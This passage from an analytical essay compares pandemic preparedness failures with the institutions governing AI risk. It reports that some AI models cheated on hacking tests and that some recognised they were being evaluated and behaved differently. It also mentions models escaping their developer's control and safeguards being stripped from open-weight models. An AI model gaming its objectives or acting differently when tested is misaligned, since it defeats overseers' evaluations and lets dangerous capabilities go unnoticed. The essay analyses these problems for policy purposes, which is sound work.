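Krakovna answered that anyone planning for a respiratory pandemic could have foreseen a mask shortage. Shah conceded that governments had also failed at familiar problems, so novelty could not excuse them.

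Shah has been largely right about causes. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling to collect points instead of finishing the race. Ten years later the British institute found models cheating in all of its hacking tests. Both cases have much the same explanation. Bengio and colleagues write that the mathematical objectives used in training often capture only part of what developers want.

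Familiarity with the problem has not solved it, though, just as knowing about the mask shortage for years did not fill the stockpile. Governments have also had the years Shah expected. In the four years since ChatGPT appeared, they have founded institutes and the EU has passed a law, but the British and American institutes still cannot compel a company to do anything.

Specialists, at least, agreed that AI risk is serious sooner than Krakovna had feared. In 2023 the heads of leading AI companies and many prominent researchers signed a statement that the risk of extinction from AI deserved as much attention as pandemics and nuclear war. Akash Wasil cites the statement in Georgetown Security Studies Review. Binding rules did not follow quickly, so agreement that a risk is serious seems to matter less than Krakovna assumed.

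She returned to the subject after the omicron variant appeared in late 2021. Britain had delayed a lockdown against the alpha variant because ministers did not want to "cancel Christmas". Canada and Britain had banned travel to keep omicron out when it was already spreading at home. She also saw the pandemic as a warning about research that makes pathogens more dangerous, since the virus might have come from a laboratory, and she saw no serious effort to ban such research. President Trump suspended federal funding for it in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began.

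But Krakovna also thought governments had reacted faster to omicron than to the original virus. She took this as a sign that institutions improve with practice, at least against warnings that resemble earlier ones, and that limited AI disasters might train them in the same way. Later evidence mostly fits this view. In 2026, WHO raised its alarm over Ebola within days, and after several security incidents, the American government told AI developers to report such incidents. Neither case shows that practice helps against an unfamiliar danger.

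### Which differences help, and which hurt?

The most capable AI is much easier to monitor than new viruses because it comes from a few known companies, whereas a virus can emerge from any farm, forest or laboratory. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars, and nearly nine in ten of the notable models released in 2024 came from the United States or China. However, this concentration creates a risk after release, because hospitals, banks and schools rely on the same few models, and a flaw in one can affect all of them at once.

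Competition among these companies, however, discourages caution. A firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, and much of the harm from a bad release would fall on people who never bought the product. Governments add to the pressure because they see AI as a source of national strength, whereas they had no comparable reason to want COVID-19 to spread.

The companies also hold most of the evidence. They know what data they trained on and what went wrong, and they have more capable systems in-house than any they sell. WHO depended on Beijing for information in a similar way, but AI regulators have an advantage. In early January 2020 nobody yet knew how easily the virus spread, whereas AI developers already have on file much of what a government needs to know about their models. The law could require them to disclose this information, and the EU, China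 and the United States have all begun to require some of it.

AI institutions are also at a disadvantage because nobody has settled what to count. Epidemiologists can count cases and deaths and, within weeks of an outbreak, estimate how many people each patient infects. Nuclear engineers have an international scale for rating accidents. Mengesha points out that AI harms often lack clear boundaries. Psychological harm may build up slowly in vulnerable users, and a cyberattack may turn into a biosafety problem if it hits a laboratory. Wasil makes the related point that biological threats all involve an organism that scientists can study, while AI threats range from terrorism to a system nobody controls, and the most worrying involve models that do not exist yet.

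This makes it harder to agree that an emergency has begun, most of all when the danger is loss of control. The problem is smaller for dangers that engineers can already describe precisely, such as a bank outage or a stolen password.

Lessons from pandemics also carry over less well because AI changes so quickly. The genome of the COVID-19 virus changed so little in 2020 that vaccines designed in January still worked in December. Bengio and colleagues found that by the end of 2025 AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By late 2026 agents often finished jobs that take a skilled person a day or more. The EU took more than three years to bring its AI Act from proposal into force. The Act's rules can also go out of date without anyone breaking them, because its threshold counts the computing power used in training,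 and developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer each time it answers.

One benefit of fast change in AI is that institutions get more practice. Severe pandemics come decades apart, so most officials who handle one have never seen another. AI developers release important models every few months, and each release lets an institute rehearse its tests and its contacts with ministers. Mengesha doubts that institutions can rely on learning by doing, because the harms may be too severe and the time to respond too short. He is probably right about an actual emergency, but institutes can improve their routine testing and reporting between emergencies.

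The most awkward difference from pandemics is that an AI model can behave differently when tested. According to Nolan's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025), Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested. Bengio and colleagues warn that this has become more common and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. The boat-racing program of 2016 could not have had this problem, which counts against Shah's expectation that the difficulties would stay much the same.

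AI models can learn in training to recognise a test and behave differently during it, without anyone programming them to. Nothing in virology is quite like this. A closer precedent is the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which the company admitted that it had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleaner during it. Researchers had noticed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Institutes may likewise need to observe models in ordinary use as well as in the laboratory. The British institute depends heavily on pre-deployment testing, which is less reliable when models can recognise a test.

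Lastly, a government can require records, inspections or a delay from an AI developer, but it can't give orders to a virus. Countries already restrict dangerous biological research to approved facilities, as Wasil notes, and could do the same for AI. The ability to regulate developers is the best reason to expect AI institutions to do better than the pandemic ones, although companies can lobby against the rules.

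The advantage mostly ends once a developer publishes a model's weights. Users can strip out the safeguards more easily, and the developer cannot see what they do with the model. Officials then have to limit the damage from something already in circulation, much as they do with a disease. The best downloadable models trail the closed ones by only months, so officials have little time to act while orders to a few companies can still work.

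### How much can one pandemic prove?

COVID-19 is a single event. Researchers can learn a good deal about governments by comparing about 200 of their responses, but all of those governments faced the same virus and the same WHO. WHO's own response to COVID-19 is only one case, and its record in other outbreaks is mixed. In 2009 it declared an emergency over H1N1 influenza within days of learning of the outbreak, and critics accused it of overreacting when the disease turned out to be mild. In 2014 it didn't declare one over Ebola until August, after the virus had been spreading for months.

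People also judge preparedness bodies by the failure that made them famous. In July 2014 a traveller brought Ebola to Lagos, one of the largest cities in Africa. Nigerian officials used staff and an emergency centre from the country's polio programme to trace nearly 900 contacts. Few people outside public health remember the outbreak, which ended with 20 cases and eight deaths.

If preparedness stopped nine out of ten dangerous outbreaks, someone who studied only the pandemics would see only its failures and could not tell it from a system that stopped nothing. The record of AI institutes is hard to judge for the same reason, since the flaws that developers fixed after British tests might have led to serious harm or to none.

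Before January 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong when the year changed. Some people concluded that the work had succeeded, while others concluded that the danger had never been large, partly because countries that spent much less also had few failures.

Counting the hidden successes would make preparedness bodies look more competent, but it would not show that the danger is small. If each outbreak has an independent 10 per cent chance of getting past them, the probability that at least one of seven does is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent. An AI institute that stopped 90 per cent of threats would be good at its job but still inadequate if a single failure could be irreversible.

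The pandemic should change expectations about AI institutions somewhat, but not radically. Krakovna wrote in the discussion of her post that it had changed her assessment of AI risk only slightly. She thought the response after January 2020 was most relevant to an AI transition lasting months, while the state of preparedness before 2020 was the better guide to one lasting years.

### Failures of government and failures of disease control

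How far the lesson of a pandemic failure carries over to AI also depends on what caused the failure. Most of the failures had some causes that would affect almost any government programme and others that depend on the nature of infectious disease.

| Pandemic failure | General cause | Cause specific to disease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rankings misjudged countries | Documents are easier to score than the will to use them | Countries with good death registers looked worse |
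| Money drained away | Voters do not notice a disaster that was prevented | Hospitals could buy their own masks in normal years |
| The alarm brought little action | Acting early has an immediate, visible cost | Testing only travellers hid local spread |
| Nobody enforced the rules | States guard their sovereignty | Many countries lacked laboratories |
| Plans did not fit the threat | Planners concentrate on the danger they know best | Influenza spreads too fast for contact tracing to work well |

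General causes carry over better, partly because the evidence for them comes from more than COVID-19. American voters ignored spending on flood defences, and American planners concentrated on terrorism after 2001. The financial crisis and the WannaCry attack differed from the pandemic in how much reform followed, which helps to show which causes are specific to disease. The same finance ministries and parliaments decide the budgets of health agencies and AI institutes, so there is little reason to think their habits will change with the subject.

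Mengesha finds the same incentives in AI without relying on the comparison with disease. Preparing for failure benefits everyone a little, but the cost falls on the few companies that would have to slow down or pay for standby capacity. Sovereignty is also a real obstacle. International rules can limit governments' freedom to experiment, and Bengio and colleagues note that negotiations among countries with different priorities can take a long time.

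These pressures make failure more likely but not certain. Politicians in Taiwan and South Korea also face elections, but after their own outbreaks both places prepared well.

A disease-specific cause is relevant to AI only if something in AI works the same way. Undercounted deaths have a close equivalent in the accidents that careless developers never report. The speed of influenza has no equivalent, and a general lesson about contact tracing from Britain's experience would not be useful for AI. But the error of building one assumption into every plan does carry over.

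### Pandemic preparedness as a defence against AI misuse

AI is also directly linked to pandemic risk, because it may help people create dangerous pathogens. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Scientists have since used AI to help produce new viruses. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) calls for layers of defence to be in place before anyone proves that AI can produce an effective weapon. Waiting for that proof would repeat the error of January 2020, when health authorities waited for firm evidence before acting on COVID-19.

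In *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that AI makes pandemic preparedness more valuable. He compares using AI to having a tutor who helps with each problem as it comes up, rather than reading a manual. He cites five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which researchers used its models in ways that could support work on biological weapons, though nobody knows whether they meant to build any.

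Suppose that each year there is a 2 per cent chance of a pandemic that would kill 20 million people, and that better preparedness would halve the deaths. Preparedness would then save an average of 0.02 × 20 million × 0.5 = 200,000 lives a year. If AI raised the chance to 3 per cent, the same preparedness would save 300,000. Existing defences might work less well against a pathogen that someone had altered, but even if they prevented only a quarter of the deaths in the additional pandemics, the total would be 250,000. These figures are invented, but under any similar assumptions preparedness becomes more valuable as the risk rises.

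Kaelber (2026), who studies how viruses jump between species and uses AI in his research, reaches a similar view in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*. He thinks the near-term threat resembles the threat from natural pandemics and older weapons programmes closely enough that the main defence is being able to stop known viruses. He rejects both the fear that AI will soon invent a virus that ends civilisation and the claim that it adds nothing to the danger. He also doubts that slowing chatbot development would do much against biological threats, because specialised tools matter more for this kind of work.

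If he is right, an AI institute that only tests chatbots will miss part of the biological risk. Restrictions on models still seem worthwhile because they may stop some people from trying, but they cannot be the only defence when anyone can download capable biological models. A writer in the law and national security publication Lawfare likewise wants resilience to become the basis of American biosecurity policy. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for investment in disease surveillance, diagnostics and medical countermeasures, and in testing and safeguarding the models.

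Tabarrok accepts that AI can speed up work on vaccines, but he doubts that institutions will keep pace, and he does not expect politicians to be unusually wise or farsighted. He therefore wants governments to agree on public triggers in advance and to prepare what they will need, including libraries of vaccines developed ahead of time, plans for trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and a trust fund.

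He thinks these measures need little continuing money or attention. That is true of a trial plan, which officials can keep on file for years. It is less true of monitoring wastewater for pathogens, which he also proposes, because somebody has to collect and analyse samples every week. Congress can also cut a trust fund in a later budget, as it did with the public health fund it created in 2010.

This defence covers only one of the dangers from AI. Vaccines and masks do nothing against a cyberattack or a model that has escaped its developer's control. Responsibility for the biological danger is also divided between AI institutes, which test whether a model could help an attacker, and health departments, which pay for the laboratories that would detect the attack. In the United States, the government has kept testing models for biological risks while the CDC has lost more than a quarter of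 its staff. Ministers who count only their AI institute's budget as spending on AI safety will not notice that cuts to public health weaken the defence against a biological attack.
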